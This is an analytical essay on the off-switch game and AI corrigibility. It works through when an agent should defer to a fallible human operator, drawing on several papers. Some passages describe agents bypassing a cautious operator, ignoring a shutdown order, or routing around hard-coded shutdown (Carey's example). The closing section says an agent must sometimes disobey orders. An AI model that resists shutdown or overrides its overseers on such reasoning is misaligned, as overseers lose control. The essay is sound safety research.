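The operator's decision depends only on the sign of U and on which utility function she has, so the paper sorts all the possible games into four groups. The table shows what the agent's best moves would be in each group if it knew which group it was in.

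| | Operator maximises u | Operator maximises −u |
|---|---|---|
| U ≥ 0 | act or wait | act |
| U < 0 | wait or switch off | switch off |

An agent that knew the sign of U would never need to wait, because either acting or switching itself off would always do just as well. Waiting is useful to an agent that doesn't know the sign. Waiting gives the best result in both cells of the left-hand column, but a bad result in both cells of the right-hand column.

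To weigh these up, the agent needs five numbers, which the paper calls primary statistics:

- P(U ≥ 0), the probability that the action is beneficial or at least harmless
- P(right | U ≥ 0), the probability that the operator allows such an action
- P(right | U < 0), the probability that she stops a harmful action
- E[U | U ≥ 0], the average value of the action if it is beneficial
- E[U | U < 0], its average value if it is harmful, which is a negative number

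If "wrong" stands for the opposite of "right", waiting is worth

P(U ≥ 0) × P(right | U ≥ 0) × E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) × P(wrong | U < 0) × E[U | U < 0]

The first term is the benefit she lets through, and the second is the harm. In the last term of the printed Theorem 9, "right" should be "wrong", as in the theorem's proof. Corollary 10, on when acting beats waiting, can never hold as printed, because it requires two terms that are never positive to add up to more than 0.

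Subtracting the value of acting gives the correct rule. Waiting is at least as good as acting when

P(U < 0) × P(right | U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ≥ P(U ≥ 0) × P(wrong | U ≥ 0) × E[U | U ≥ 0]

For waiting to be at least as good as acting immediately, the expected harm that the operator stops must be at least as large as the expected benefit that she blocks. For waiting to be at least as good as switching off, the expected benefit that she lets through must be at least as large as the expected harm that she lets through.

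### Needless presses and missed presses

Robbie's original belief about the hotel, with U anywhere from −40 to 60, gives a 60 per cent chance of a gain averaging 30 and a 40 per cent chance of a loss averaging 20. Let q be the probability that she stops a booking she would have liked (a needless press), and m the probability that she lets through one she will dislike (a missed press). Waiting is then worth

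18(1 − q) − 8m

and booking at once is worth 10, so Robbie is willing to wait as long as 18q + 8m ≤ 8. A percentage point of needless presses costs more than twice as much as a percentage point of missed ones, because he thinks welcome bookings both likelier and larger in their stakes.

If the two error rates are equal, this gives the earlier limit of about 31 per cent (8/26). If Harriet never misses a bad booking, Robbie tolerates a needless-press rate of up to 8/18, or about 44 per cent. If she never presses needlessly, there is no limit on how many bad bookings she can miss. Even when m is 1, waiting is worth 10, the same as booking, because she never uses the switch.

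Suppose a cautious Harriet stops every bad booking but also 45 per cent of the good ones, so she is wrong in 27 per cent of all cases. Waiting for her is worth 9.9, while booking without asking is worth 10, so Robbie doesn't ask. A lax Harriet allows every good booking but stops only one bad one in ten. She is wrong more often, in 36 per cent of all cases, but waiting for her is worth 10.8, so Robbie asks. An agent that expects its action to be beneficial therefore has more reason to bypass the cautious operator, even though many people would rather have her in charge of the off switch. If Robbie's belief is sound, bypassing the cautious Harriet serves her interests, but only by 0.1, and a small error in his estimate of the harm would make asking the better choice.

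For an agent that expects harm, the roles of the two errors swap. Its best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, so an operator can make waiting worse only by letting bad actions through. The table gives the highest error rates at which this agent and Neth's more confident assistant would still wait.

| Belief about U (all values equally likely) | Equal error rates | Needless presses only | Missed presses only |
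|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 31% | 44% | no limit |
| −60 to 40 | 31% | no limit | 44% |
| −10 to 90 | 1.2% | 1.2% | no limit |

Lopsided errors also break the symmetry between a belief and its mirror image, which the proof of the noise threshold relies on. If Harriet switches the agent off for 30 per cent of good bookings and misses 10 per cent of bad ones, Δ is 1.8 for the belief from −40 to 60 and 3.8 for its mirror image, from −60 to 40.

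### Which good actions does she stop?

The formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* is correct only if the operator's errors on good actions don't depend on how good those actions are, because it multiplies the probability that she allows a good action by the average value of all good actions. The same goes for harmful actions. The formula is therefore less general than the paper's claim to cover any belief and any way her errors might depend on U.

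The formula undervalues waiting if, for example, a fussy Harriet stops every booking worth less than 30 to her. She stops all the bad bookings, so m is 0, and half of the good ones, so q is 0.5. With these values, the formula puts the value of waiting at 9, which implies that Robbie should book without asking. But the good bookings she stops are worth only 15 on average, while those she allows are worth 45 on average. She allows 30 per cent of all bookings, so waiting is really worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5, and Robbie should ask.

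The rule in words still holds here. She stops an expected harm of 8 and gives up an expected benefit of only 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. To apply the rule, an agent has to average separately over the good and the harmful actions she would actually stop. The noisily rational operator also errs mostly when the stakes are small, and the five statistics undervalue her judgement too. At a noise of 43, the limit for Robbie's uniform belief, the value of waiting calculated from them is 8.8, when the true value is 10.

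### Is a utility-minimising human artificial?

Benavoli and colleagues found it counterintuitive to model a non-rational human as someone who minimises utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call the assumption unrealistic in a December 2025 follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

The player with the utility function −u is a bookkeeping device and doesn't describe anyone's motives. The value of waiting depends on how likely Harriet is to make an error, not on whether she misheard the question, was half asleep or wanted to ruin her own holiday. Agrawal and colleagues note that the human is not an active player in their analysis of the game. The agent makes the only decision and represents her by probabilities. Its calculation is therefore the same for an erratic person with a fixed goal as for a rational person with a random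 goal.

The equivalence would fail in a game with more options or with messages. If a fallible Harriet had three hotels to choose from and missed the best, she might well take the second best, whereas a player maximising −u would always take the worst. If the operator could inform the agent before it moved, a player maximising −u would mislead it, which a merely careless person has no reason to do. The complaint is therefore weak against the two-option game but stronger against using the device in a game with messages.

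Benavoli and colleagues also object that the agent in the earlier model never learns what the operator prefers. This is a better criticism. The five statistics simply arrive from outside, with no account of how an agent would obtain them or why the operator errs as often as she does. (Their summary of the model has a slip of its own. They read one of its probabilities as the chance that the agent is uncertain, when it is the chance that U is at least 0.)

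### Learning what she likes from her choices

Their own model is a signalling game, in which one player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, does not. The sender sends a message, then the receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and moves. Here the operator is the sender, and her message is a list of choices she has made between options. The agent reads the list and then carries out a new option x, keeps to the status quo o, or defers. If it defers, the operator chooses between x and o, a step that ordinary signalling games lack. U is now her utility for x minus her utility for o, so keeping to the status quo corresponds to switching off.

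The running example is a risotto recipe in which only the amount of butter can change, from 1 to 9. The status quo is the best recipe the operator knows, and x is a recipe the agent suggests. The agent sees eight of her comparisons, including that she prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, and 1 to 9. From these, it has to work out how much she likes the risotto at every amount of butter in the range.

It does so with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Each comparison makes the curves that agree with it more probable. The result is an average curve with a band of uncertainty around it. For any two recipes, this gives an approximately normal belief about U, whose μ and σ come from data instead of being taken as given, as they were in the earlier formulas.

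However, they do not come from data alone. Clear-cut comparisons show the order of her preferences but not their size, so, as Benavoli and colleagues point out, the agent can learn her curve only up to transformations that preserve the order. After 30 comparisons, the average curve puts the recipes in the same order as her real one but has a different shape. The decision to wait depends on how bad a bad risotto would be compared with how good a good one would be, so it depends on which shapes the agent's prior favours. Neth's objection that deference to a fallible operator depends on the prior therefore applies here too. The model also assumes that both players know the prior and the operator's level of noise. Benavoli and colleagues concede that a shared prior is unlikely in real applications, and they would like to find priors that favour deferring.

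### An operator who cannot tell two options apart

The operator's mistakes come from a limit of discernibility, expressed as a random-utility model with normal errors. If the error in each option's apparent utility has standard deviation s, she allows the action with probability

Φ(U / (√2 × s))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (The √2 is missing from this formula in the first paper, and the follow-up supplies it.) She makes the wrong choice 24 per cent of the time when the options differ by s, 8 per cent at twice that difference and under 2 per cent at three times. Between two risottos with almost the same butter, she might as well toss a coin.

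For a normal belief about U, waiting is worth this much more than the status quo:

μΦ(μ/v) + (σ²/v)φ(μ/v), where v = √(σ² + 2s²)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first term is what waiting would be worth if the operator allowed the action just as often but without regard to its value, like the lightning in the first example. The second is the covariance between permission and value. With Robbie's mean of 10 and standard deviation of 28.9, and an s of 20, the terms come to 6.0 and 8.0. Waiting is worth 14.0, against 10 for acting.

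Benavoli and colleagues use the general form of this expression to prove four results, which depend on whether the operator has such a limit and whether the agent has any doubt about her utility.

| | Agent certain | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Operator rational | waiting ties with the best alternative | waiting is always optimal |
| Operator limited | waiting is never optimal | waiting is optimal if the formula gives at least the value of the best alternative |

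They conclude that only an uncertain agent will defer to a limited operator. This matches the results of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but the model uses beliefs that an agent could learn from someone's choices. Uncertainty is not sufficient in this model, since a large enough s gives acting or doing nothing a higher value than deferring.

In a variant of the model, the operator chooses correctly when the options differ by more than s, and otherwise reports that she cannot separate them instead of guessing. If she answers "either", the agent has two possible payoffs, and the model subtracts a small penalty from both because she has not settled the matter. An agent with no uncertainty now does better to decide for itself when the options lie within s of each other. When they lie further apart, waiting for her ties with the best alternative because she never errs. The paper repeats its conclusion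 that deference to a limited operator requires uncertainty, but its proposition supports a weaker claim, because in this variant an agent with no uncertainty has no reason to avoid deferring when the difference is clear.

In the variant, whether an uncertain agent defers depends on its attitude to unsettled payoffs. Under one criterion, it defers only if the worse of the two expected payoffs from deferring at least matches the best alternative. Under the other, it is enough for the better of the two to do so.

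The agent can also take the operator's limits into account when it decides what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare three rules. A "natural" agent proposes the option with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the better of x and o would always be chosen. A "corporate" agent proposes the option the operator is most likely to accept, and a "collaborative" agent proposes the one with the best expected result after her noisy decision. If the operator is rational and the agent knows her utility, the corporate agent might propose anything she prefers to the status quo, however slight the improvement. The collaborative agent favours proposals whose merit she can recognise, which seems best suited to working with someone of limited ability.

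Both papers also claim that the operator never has a reason to deceive the agent, because it is trying to maximise her utility. She has no reason to want it to be wrong about her, but literal honesty is not always the best way to give it accurate beliefs. In Russell's paperclip example, Harriet did better when she made the choice that taught Robbie more, instead of the one she would have made alone. An operator who can send only a few comparisons might similarly choose them for their effect on the agent.

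### When asking has a price

So far the messages themselves have not reduced the operator's utility. Benavoli and colleagues then suppose that each one does. The loss from her original list of choices is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot affect the decision. Deferring requires one further exchange, and the agent should defer only if Δ, calculated without the loss from messages, is at least as large as the utility lost in that exchange.

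If asking reduces the payoff at all, an agent with no uncertainty avoids supervision, even by a rational operator, because waiting is now worse than its best alternative. An uncertain agent tolerates less operator error than before. If each question reduces Harriet's payoff by 2, Robbie's condition for asking becomes 18q + 8m ≤ 6, and the limit for equal error rates falls from 31 to 23 per cent. Even if Harriet never presses needlessly, Robbie now stops asking once she misses more than 75 per cent of the bad bookings.

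The paper advises an operator who values her off switch not to penalise messages. She can follow this advice if the penalty is one she has chosen to impose, but not if the loss is her own time. The way the paper measures the loss from a message is also questionable. It deducts a fixed fraction of the absolute utility of the status quo, because utility has no natural scale. But utility has no natural zero either. In the original off-switch game, being switched off is worth 0 by convention, and under that convention the deduction would always be 0.

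### Options she cannot compare

An operator may see how two options differ and still not rank one above the other. Suppose a hotel is 30 points better than staying at home for comfort and 20 points worse for expense, and Harriet has no fixed way to weigh comfort against expense. Benavoli and colleagues model such a person with two utility functions. When she has to choose anyway, they assume that she takes a weighted average of the two, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next.

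Her choices then look noisy to the agent. If her weight on comfort averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the hotel is worth 5 to her on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 50 = 5. She therefore turns it down about 16 per cent of the time. If the hotel had been 30 better for comfort and 20 better for expense, no change of weight could have altered her answer. Her apparent errors cluster where her two aims conflict, unlike those of someone who can't tell close options apart. An agent with no doubt about her utility would take these reversals for mistakes and never defer to her.

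Benavoli and colleagues apply this to language models. Developers commonly show people two answers from a model, ask which is better, and train the model on the replies. The annotator usually has no way to say that she cannot compare them, so the researchers call the current alignment procedure flawed from the start. They prove only that forced choices make her answers look noisier, and that an agent must then avoid supervision if it has no uncertainty, but such an agent would avoid any operator it thought fallible. More generally, if neither option is better for Harriet, neither answer is a mistake, and an agent would be wrong to model one as an error and overrule her to correct it.

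Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the operator say that the options are incomparable. (A separate proposal for shutdown puts gaps in the agent's preferences rather than the operator's.) The agent then keeps both utilities and compares moves by dominance, for instance counting one move as better only if it does better on both. If x is not better than o, the operator keeps the status quo. Under these rules, when the operator is rational, waiting for her is never dominated, which they say recovers the result for a single utility.

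With a single utility and a rational operator, acting could never beat waiting, and it was strictly worse if the agent was uncertain. With two utilities, acting may be undominated as well. For example, Robbie may know that the hotel is more comfortable for Harriet than staying at home, but also more expensive. If he waits, she stays at home, and if he books, she gets an outcome that is neither better nor worse. Dominance therefore permits him to wait, but also to book without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that an agent in this position remains undecided and takes no action, but that is an additional rule, because dominance gives the agent no reason to prefer inaction.

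## Can the agent tell a mistaken press from a well-founded one?

An agent has no direct access to its operator's reliability. It has to work from an estimate of her policy, π̂(U), so the incentive it calculates is

Δ̂ = E[π̂(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

This formula does not include the policy Harriet actually follows. So when Robbie took her noise to be 50 instead of 20, his Δ̂ was negative although the true Δ was positive, and he booked without asking.

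### What a press tells the agent

An agent that expects its action to be beneficial waits only if a press would lower its estimate of U to 0 or below. How far a press lowers that estimate depends on how reliable the agent thinks the operator is. The table shows what Robbie would think the hotel was worth after a press, if his belief before the press was a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 28.9.

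| Noise Robbie attributes to Harriet | His estimate of U after a press | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | −20 | asks |
| 20 | −8 | asks |
| 41.7 | 0 | is indifferent |
| 100 | 6 | books without asking |
| no limit (coin toss) | 10 | books without asking |

If Harriet is in fact rational, the first row is correct, and a Robbie who believes either of the last two rows would prevent a press that saves her 20 on average.

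He can also make the opposite mistake. If her noise is 100 and he takes it to be 20, he waits when he should have booked, and she loses 2.7 on average. That is nearly as much as the 3.2 she loses when her noise is 20 and he books without asking. But over many bookings, an agent that waits sees her decisions and may notice that they are poor. An agent that never asks gets no such evidence, so its low opinion of her can last indefinitely.

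A press is harder to interpret when Robbie is unsure how reliable Harriet is, because it is evidence about her as well as about the hotel. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she is rational and that she tosses a coin. If he originally believes that U lies anywhere from −40 to 60, he expects a rational Harriet to press 40 per cent of the time and a coin-tosser 50 per cent. A press would lower the chance that she is rational only slightly, to 44 per cent, and his estimate of U would fall from 10 to −3.3. Because that is below zero, he asks her before booking. In Neth's version, where U runs from −10 to 90, a rational Harriet would press only 10 per cent of the time. A press would then cut the chance that she is rational to one in six, and his estimate of U would still be 32.5. He books without asking, because he would attribute most presses to her poor judgement.

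### One press, three readings

Suppose Robbie proposes a hotel and Harriet presses the switch. He could read the press in at least three ways:

- The hotel is worth −25 to her, and she rationally wants to stop the booking.
- The hotel is worth 25 to her, and her finger slipped.
- The hotel is worth 25 to her, and she systematically chooses the opposite of what she wants.

With more observations, the agent can tell a rational wish from a slip. If her noise is 20, she stops a booking worth −25 about 78 per cent of the time and one worth 25 about 22 per cent of the time. A single press therefore favours the rational reading by 3.5 to 1, and if she stops eight out of ten such bookings, the odds rise to about 1,800 to 1. The third reading, in which she likes the hotel but applies the same noisy rule in reverse, fits her behaviour exactly as well as the first however many bookings the agent observes,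 because she would also press 78 per cent of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

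Even so, every reward function remains possible. For any behaviour and any reward function R, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from R, namely the one that ignores its input and always outputs that behaviour. Watching the operator for longer cannot help, since the observer already knows everything she would do.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Simplicity might likewise favor "Harriet dislikes this hotel" over "Harriet likes it and always does the reverse of what she wants." Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

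Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, Harriet wants nothing and her planner lists what she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever she does in each situation. The shortest program for either is barely longer than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. No explanation can be much shorter than the program for her behaviour, because applying an explanation's planner to its reward always produces that behaviour.

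The most important result for the off switch is that a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes what the operator wants from its exact opposite. Let (p, R) be any explanation of her behaviour, including the true one, where p is a planner and R is a reward function. Let −R be R with every sign flipped, and let −p be the planner that flips the signs back before it plans. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

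These proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as flipping a sign are short, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is far more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a faithful account of human bias would need a lot of detail (for instance, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine) and that people often disagree about which choices are rational. The result about reversed preferences does not depend on this conjecture.

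We can work out what the reversed reading does to Δ. Suppose everything Robbie believes about the hotel comes from watching Harriet. If she pursues what she wants, the evidence puts U between −40 and 60, and she will stop the bad bookings. If she pursues the opposite, the same evidence puts U between −60 and 40, and she will let through only the bad ones. Let r be the probability he gives to the reversed reading. Booking is then worth 10(1 − 2r) and waiting is worth 18(1 − 2r), so for r up to one half

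Δ = 8(1 − 2r)

When r is 0, this is 8, as before. When r is one half, which is roughly the value Robbie would reach from simplicity alone, booking, waiting for her and switching off are all worth 0, so he has no reason to prefer any of them.

### Assumptions that rule readings out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. They note that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

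Dealing with the reversed reading takes only a weak assumption. By the formula above, Δ is positive whenever Robbie thinks Harriet is more likely to pursue what she wants than its opposite, and it is still 6.4 at r = 0.1. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect that an agent will soon conclude that its operator pursues the opposite of what she wants, though it is a reason to doubt that an agent could learn from behaviour alone how far to trust her. Ordinary biases are harder to deal with, because nobody has an equally obvious assumption for them.

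An observer can also narrow the possible readings of a person's behavior by examining how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing, and her call fits both aims. If the procedure in her head estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below a half, she wants to flatter him. To use this method, an observer has to know what the quantities in her head represent, which is an old and unsolved problem.

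Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal.

They tested this on simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how each person planned and then inferred what that person wanted. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

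| Method | Average score over 12 simulated people |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 85–86% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | −4% to 3% |

In the last row, the goals inferred without an assumption linking behaviour to goals were useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

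Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because a neural network is a poor planner. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact model of her planning scored 98 per cent, while the learned planners scored 86 or 87 per cent. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results support learning more strongly than this conclusion does. The same exact model averaged only 72 per cent over all twelve simulated people, and it scored 9 per cent when the person was noisily rational. The exact model was valuable only when its assumption about the person was nearly right. None of the tests involved real people.

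The version with known goals suggests a drill for the off switch. Robbie could propose bookings whose value to Harriet is not in doubt, such as the same room at twice the price, and count her needless and missed presses. This would let him estimate how often she makes each error without guessing her preferences. But he would have to assume that she errs as often on real proposals as in drills, and real proposals are harder to judge because their value is in doubt.

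A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing whether to risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the risk regardless of which reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist learns more from her than from the rational person.

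### How small can the error be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in inferring what someone wants. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine this for inverse reinforcement learning in two papers.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an observer who assumes noisy rationality but has the wrong value for the noise parameter β will still rank all possible courses of action correctly, given enough data. This guarantee covers no other error about the person's behaviour, and an observer who assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee under any error.

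This seems to conflict with the case where Robbie misjudged Harriet's noise and failed to ask. The explanation is that her choices depend only on the ratio U/β. If Robbie takes β to be k times its true value and learns her preferences only from her choices, he will also overestimate every value by a factor of k. The condition for waiting, |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), then becomes

k|μ| ≤ k²σ² / (2kβ)

and k cancels. His two mistakes offset each other, and he waits exactly when he should. A misjudged β does harm when his idea of the stakes comes from somewhere else. He may know the values from prices, for example, or have learned them when she was alert and estimated her noise when she was tired.

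Other errors are worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who is slightly wrong about the discount rate γ, which sets how much less a person values a reward for each step it is delayed. They measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. However small the mistake about γ, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, at which they describe the two reward functions as nearly orthogonal. The same is true of small mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes.

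This happens because some bonuses can be added to the reward without affecting behaviour. One such bonus assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. With the correct discount rate γ, each step's bonus cancels against the next, so the person behaves as she would have without it. With a slightly different γ, the cancellation leaves a remainder equal to the small difference between the two rates multiplied by Φ, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under one discount rate can therefore be very different under another.

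These are worst cases and may not be typical. It is contrived to attribute a reward function with an enormous hidden bonus to anyone, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function is not ruled out too. Still, they had presumed in their earlier paper that nearly correct assumptions would give nearly correct preferences, and their later results show that this is not guaranteed. The off-switch game itself has a single decision and no discounting. The results apply to an agent that enters the game with beliefs formed by watching someone act over time.

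### An agent with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines an agent that is mistaken about what the operator might want. At each step in his scenarios, a human recommends an action, which can be shutdown when that is available, and the AI system decides whether to follow it. The system knows the human's reward function except for one number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is known to the human.

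The system first chooses between a safe option and a risky one. If it chooses the risky option, the human can order a shutdown before the consequences follow. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error. They meant the risky option to be worth 2 − 52θ, but the faulty system calculates 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option, true value | 2 | −50 |
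| Risky option, as the faulty system calculates it | 2 | 54 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

When θ is 1, the human tells the faulty system to take the safe option. It takes the risky one, since it expects to get at least 2 whichever value θ has. She then orders a shutdown. The system treats this order as information about θ, as it should, but neither value of θ would make shutdown better than carrying on, so it carries on and she loses 50. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and reduces the average result by 2.5. Even with the best possible results in the other 95 per cent, the average is −1.05.

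The faulty system is in the same position as Robbie when he believed that the hotel was worth between 0 and 100. It is unsure what the human wants, but it wrongly rules out harm. It also allows for a small chance, below 1 per cent, that she recommends an action at random, so Δ is slightly negative. Its reasoning from these beliefs is correct.

Carey next supposes that the programmers hard-code the system to shut down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe option first and order a shutdown if the system ignores her. A correct system gives her 1 and a faulty one gives her 0, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty system can reach the risky outcome by a route on which nobody can order a shutdown. The faulty system knows about its hard-coding, so it prefers that route to avoid being stopped. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because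 a correct system would then shut itself down too.

Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on an error-free prior, reward function and classification of actions. He would prefer the guarantee to depend on one small module that watches for shutdown commands, overrides everything else, and is simple enough for programmers to verify. Even when the rest of the system has badly wrong beliefs, it must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

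The argument for relying on as little code as possible is convincing, but the conditions on the rest of the system bring back much of the original problem, as Carey's example of the bypassed button shows. Verifying the module does not show whether a faulty planner will bypass it. Carey thinks a suitable system is feasible but does not construct one. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, later proposed a design with a similar separation, in which deference is its own part of the agent's utility.

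### Fragile, but how badly?

Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, change the rules of the game but leave the agent's beliefs intact. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent can take either action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1. In the first round it proposes a, and the human tells it to shut off. The agent correctly infers that a is not worth doing. But b might turn out to be good in the 99 rounds that remain, so the agent treats the command as a rejection of a only, does nothing that round, and proposes b in the next.

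Here the agent misreads a well-founded press because the operator has so few possible answers. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still shuts the agent off, it can infer that she sees nothing worth waiting for.

Longer games also make the operator more likely to err, because she may have to judge a plan with many steps and branches. In one of Freedman and Gleave's examples, she wrongly stops 10 per cent of good plans. Robbie would tolerate that error rate under his original belief, but Neth's more confident assistant would not, because it tolerates at most 1.2 per cent. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small, simple actions that she can judge accurately, although she then has to answer many more questions.

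They conclude that corrigibility depends heavily on the details of the model. They also point out that when their agents failed, they typically paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, but their agents had correct beliefs about what the human might want. Carey's faulty system carried out the action the human had told it to stop.

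The best reply to Carey's scenario appears in the comments on Freedman and Gleave's post. Since no single model of a person will be right, the agent should keep many models in play and spread its confidence over them. Carey's numbers show how much this could achieve. Let the system give probability w to the correct sign and 1 − w to the wrong one, and suppose the human gives a mistaken shutdown order one time in a hundred. After an order to shut down, it does better to obey if

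0.99 × 0.5w × 50 > 0.01 × [0.5w × 2 + (1 − w) × 28]

where 28 is the average value of the risky option with the wrong sign. The condition is true for any w above about 1.1 per cent. A system that is almost 99 per cent sure of the wrong formula would still obey her, because the order is strong evidence and the possible loss is large.

However, the list has to include the correct sign. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible value function is intractable, so programmers will have to use shortcuts, which may leave out the possibility that matters. A longer list also gives the agent more ways to explain a press away. One comment imagines an AI system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it decides that she has a bias against admitting to her plain tastes. Adding models protects the operator only if the agent gives enough weight to those in which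 she means what she says, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the agent cannot get those weights from her behaviour.

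## What does deferring cost, and when does overruling the operator serve her better?

A designer who fears an overconfident agent could make it less sure than the evidence warrants. Δ grows with the agent's uncertainty, so this agent would wait more often, even for an erratic operator. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent too unsure of its own evaluations gets little done.

### The price of extra doubt

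The paper considers a designer who programs an agent for customers she has never met. She knows from market research how much the value of the action varies from one customer to another, and each customer can give the agent a noisy estimate of what it is worth to them. The designer can tell the agent that these estimates are noisier than they are, so that it remains unsure after hearing one. In the paper's simulation, the customers' values and the errors in their estimates both follow normal distributions. Δ, the agent's incentive to defer, rises as the designer adds doubt. The average value to customers peaks when the agent's uncertainty equals that of the true posterior, the belief it would reach by updating correctly on the estimate. Beyond that point, adding doubt still raises Δ but lowers the average value.

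The hotel example shows why. Suppose the value of a booking has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40 across customers, a customer's estimate has an error with standard deviation 30, and every customer is noisily rational with β = 20. Robbie hears an estimate x and assumes that its error has standard deviation s. His belief then has

μ = 1600x / (1600 + s²) and σ² = 1600s² / (1600 + s²)

and his condition for waiting, |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), reduces to |x| ≤ s²/40. By choosing s, the designer chooses how clear an estimate has to be before Robbie acts on it without asking.

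| Error Robbie assumes (s) | Spread of his belief (σ) | Estimates at which he waits | Average value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 12.8 |
| 15 | 14 | −5.6 to 5.6 | 13.2 |
| 30 (correct) | 24 | −22.5 to 22.5 | 13.7 |
| 45 | 30 | −50.6 to 50.6 | 13.1 |
| no limit | 40 | all | 12.1 |

When s is too small, Robbie decides alone in cases where the customer's answer would have helped. When s is too large, he asks about bookings that the estimate had nearly settled, and the customers' mistakes outweigh the benefit of their judgement. In this example, always asking is worse than never asking because the customers are fallible. If they were rational, Robbie could ask every time and average 16.0, the most that anyone could get from a single proposal.

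In the simulation, insisting on a given Δ also lowers the value more when the agent has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex. If Robbie can choose among ten such hotels, the best of his estimates has a mean μ of about 49. A proposal that good rarely needs stopping, and asking about it reduces its expected value by about 3.3. (This leaves out the operator's time, which makes every question more expensive.)

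They advise representing the agent's uncertainty accurately. But the peak falls at the correct posterior only because the designer's beliefs about her customers are correct. If some customers hate hotels far more than her market research suggests, doubt that looks excessive by her figures may protect them.

### Following orders or inferring wishes

An operator in the off-switch game can only allow or stop one proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an operator who gives an agent a series of orders. At each step she orders one of several actions, and the agent may carry out that action or a different one. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for booking a hotel might be price, quietness and distance from the station. She knows the weights, θ, and the agent has to infer them from her orders. She is noisily rational,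 meaning that she orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/β). No step affects the next, so the agent never has a reason to experiment.

The paper defines two quantities:

- Obedience is the probability that the agent follows the current order.
- The autonomy advantage is the extra value that the agent expects to produce by choosing for itself instead of following the order. (The paper also writes this as Δ, but it is not the incentive to defer.)

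A blindly obedient agent has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. An agent must sometimes disobey the operator's orders to do better than it would by always following them.

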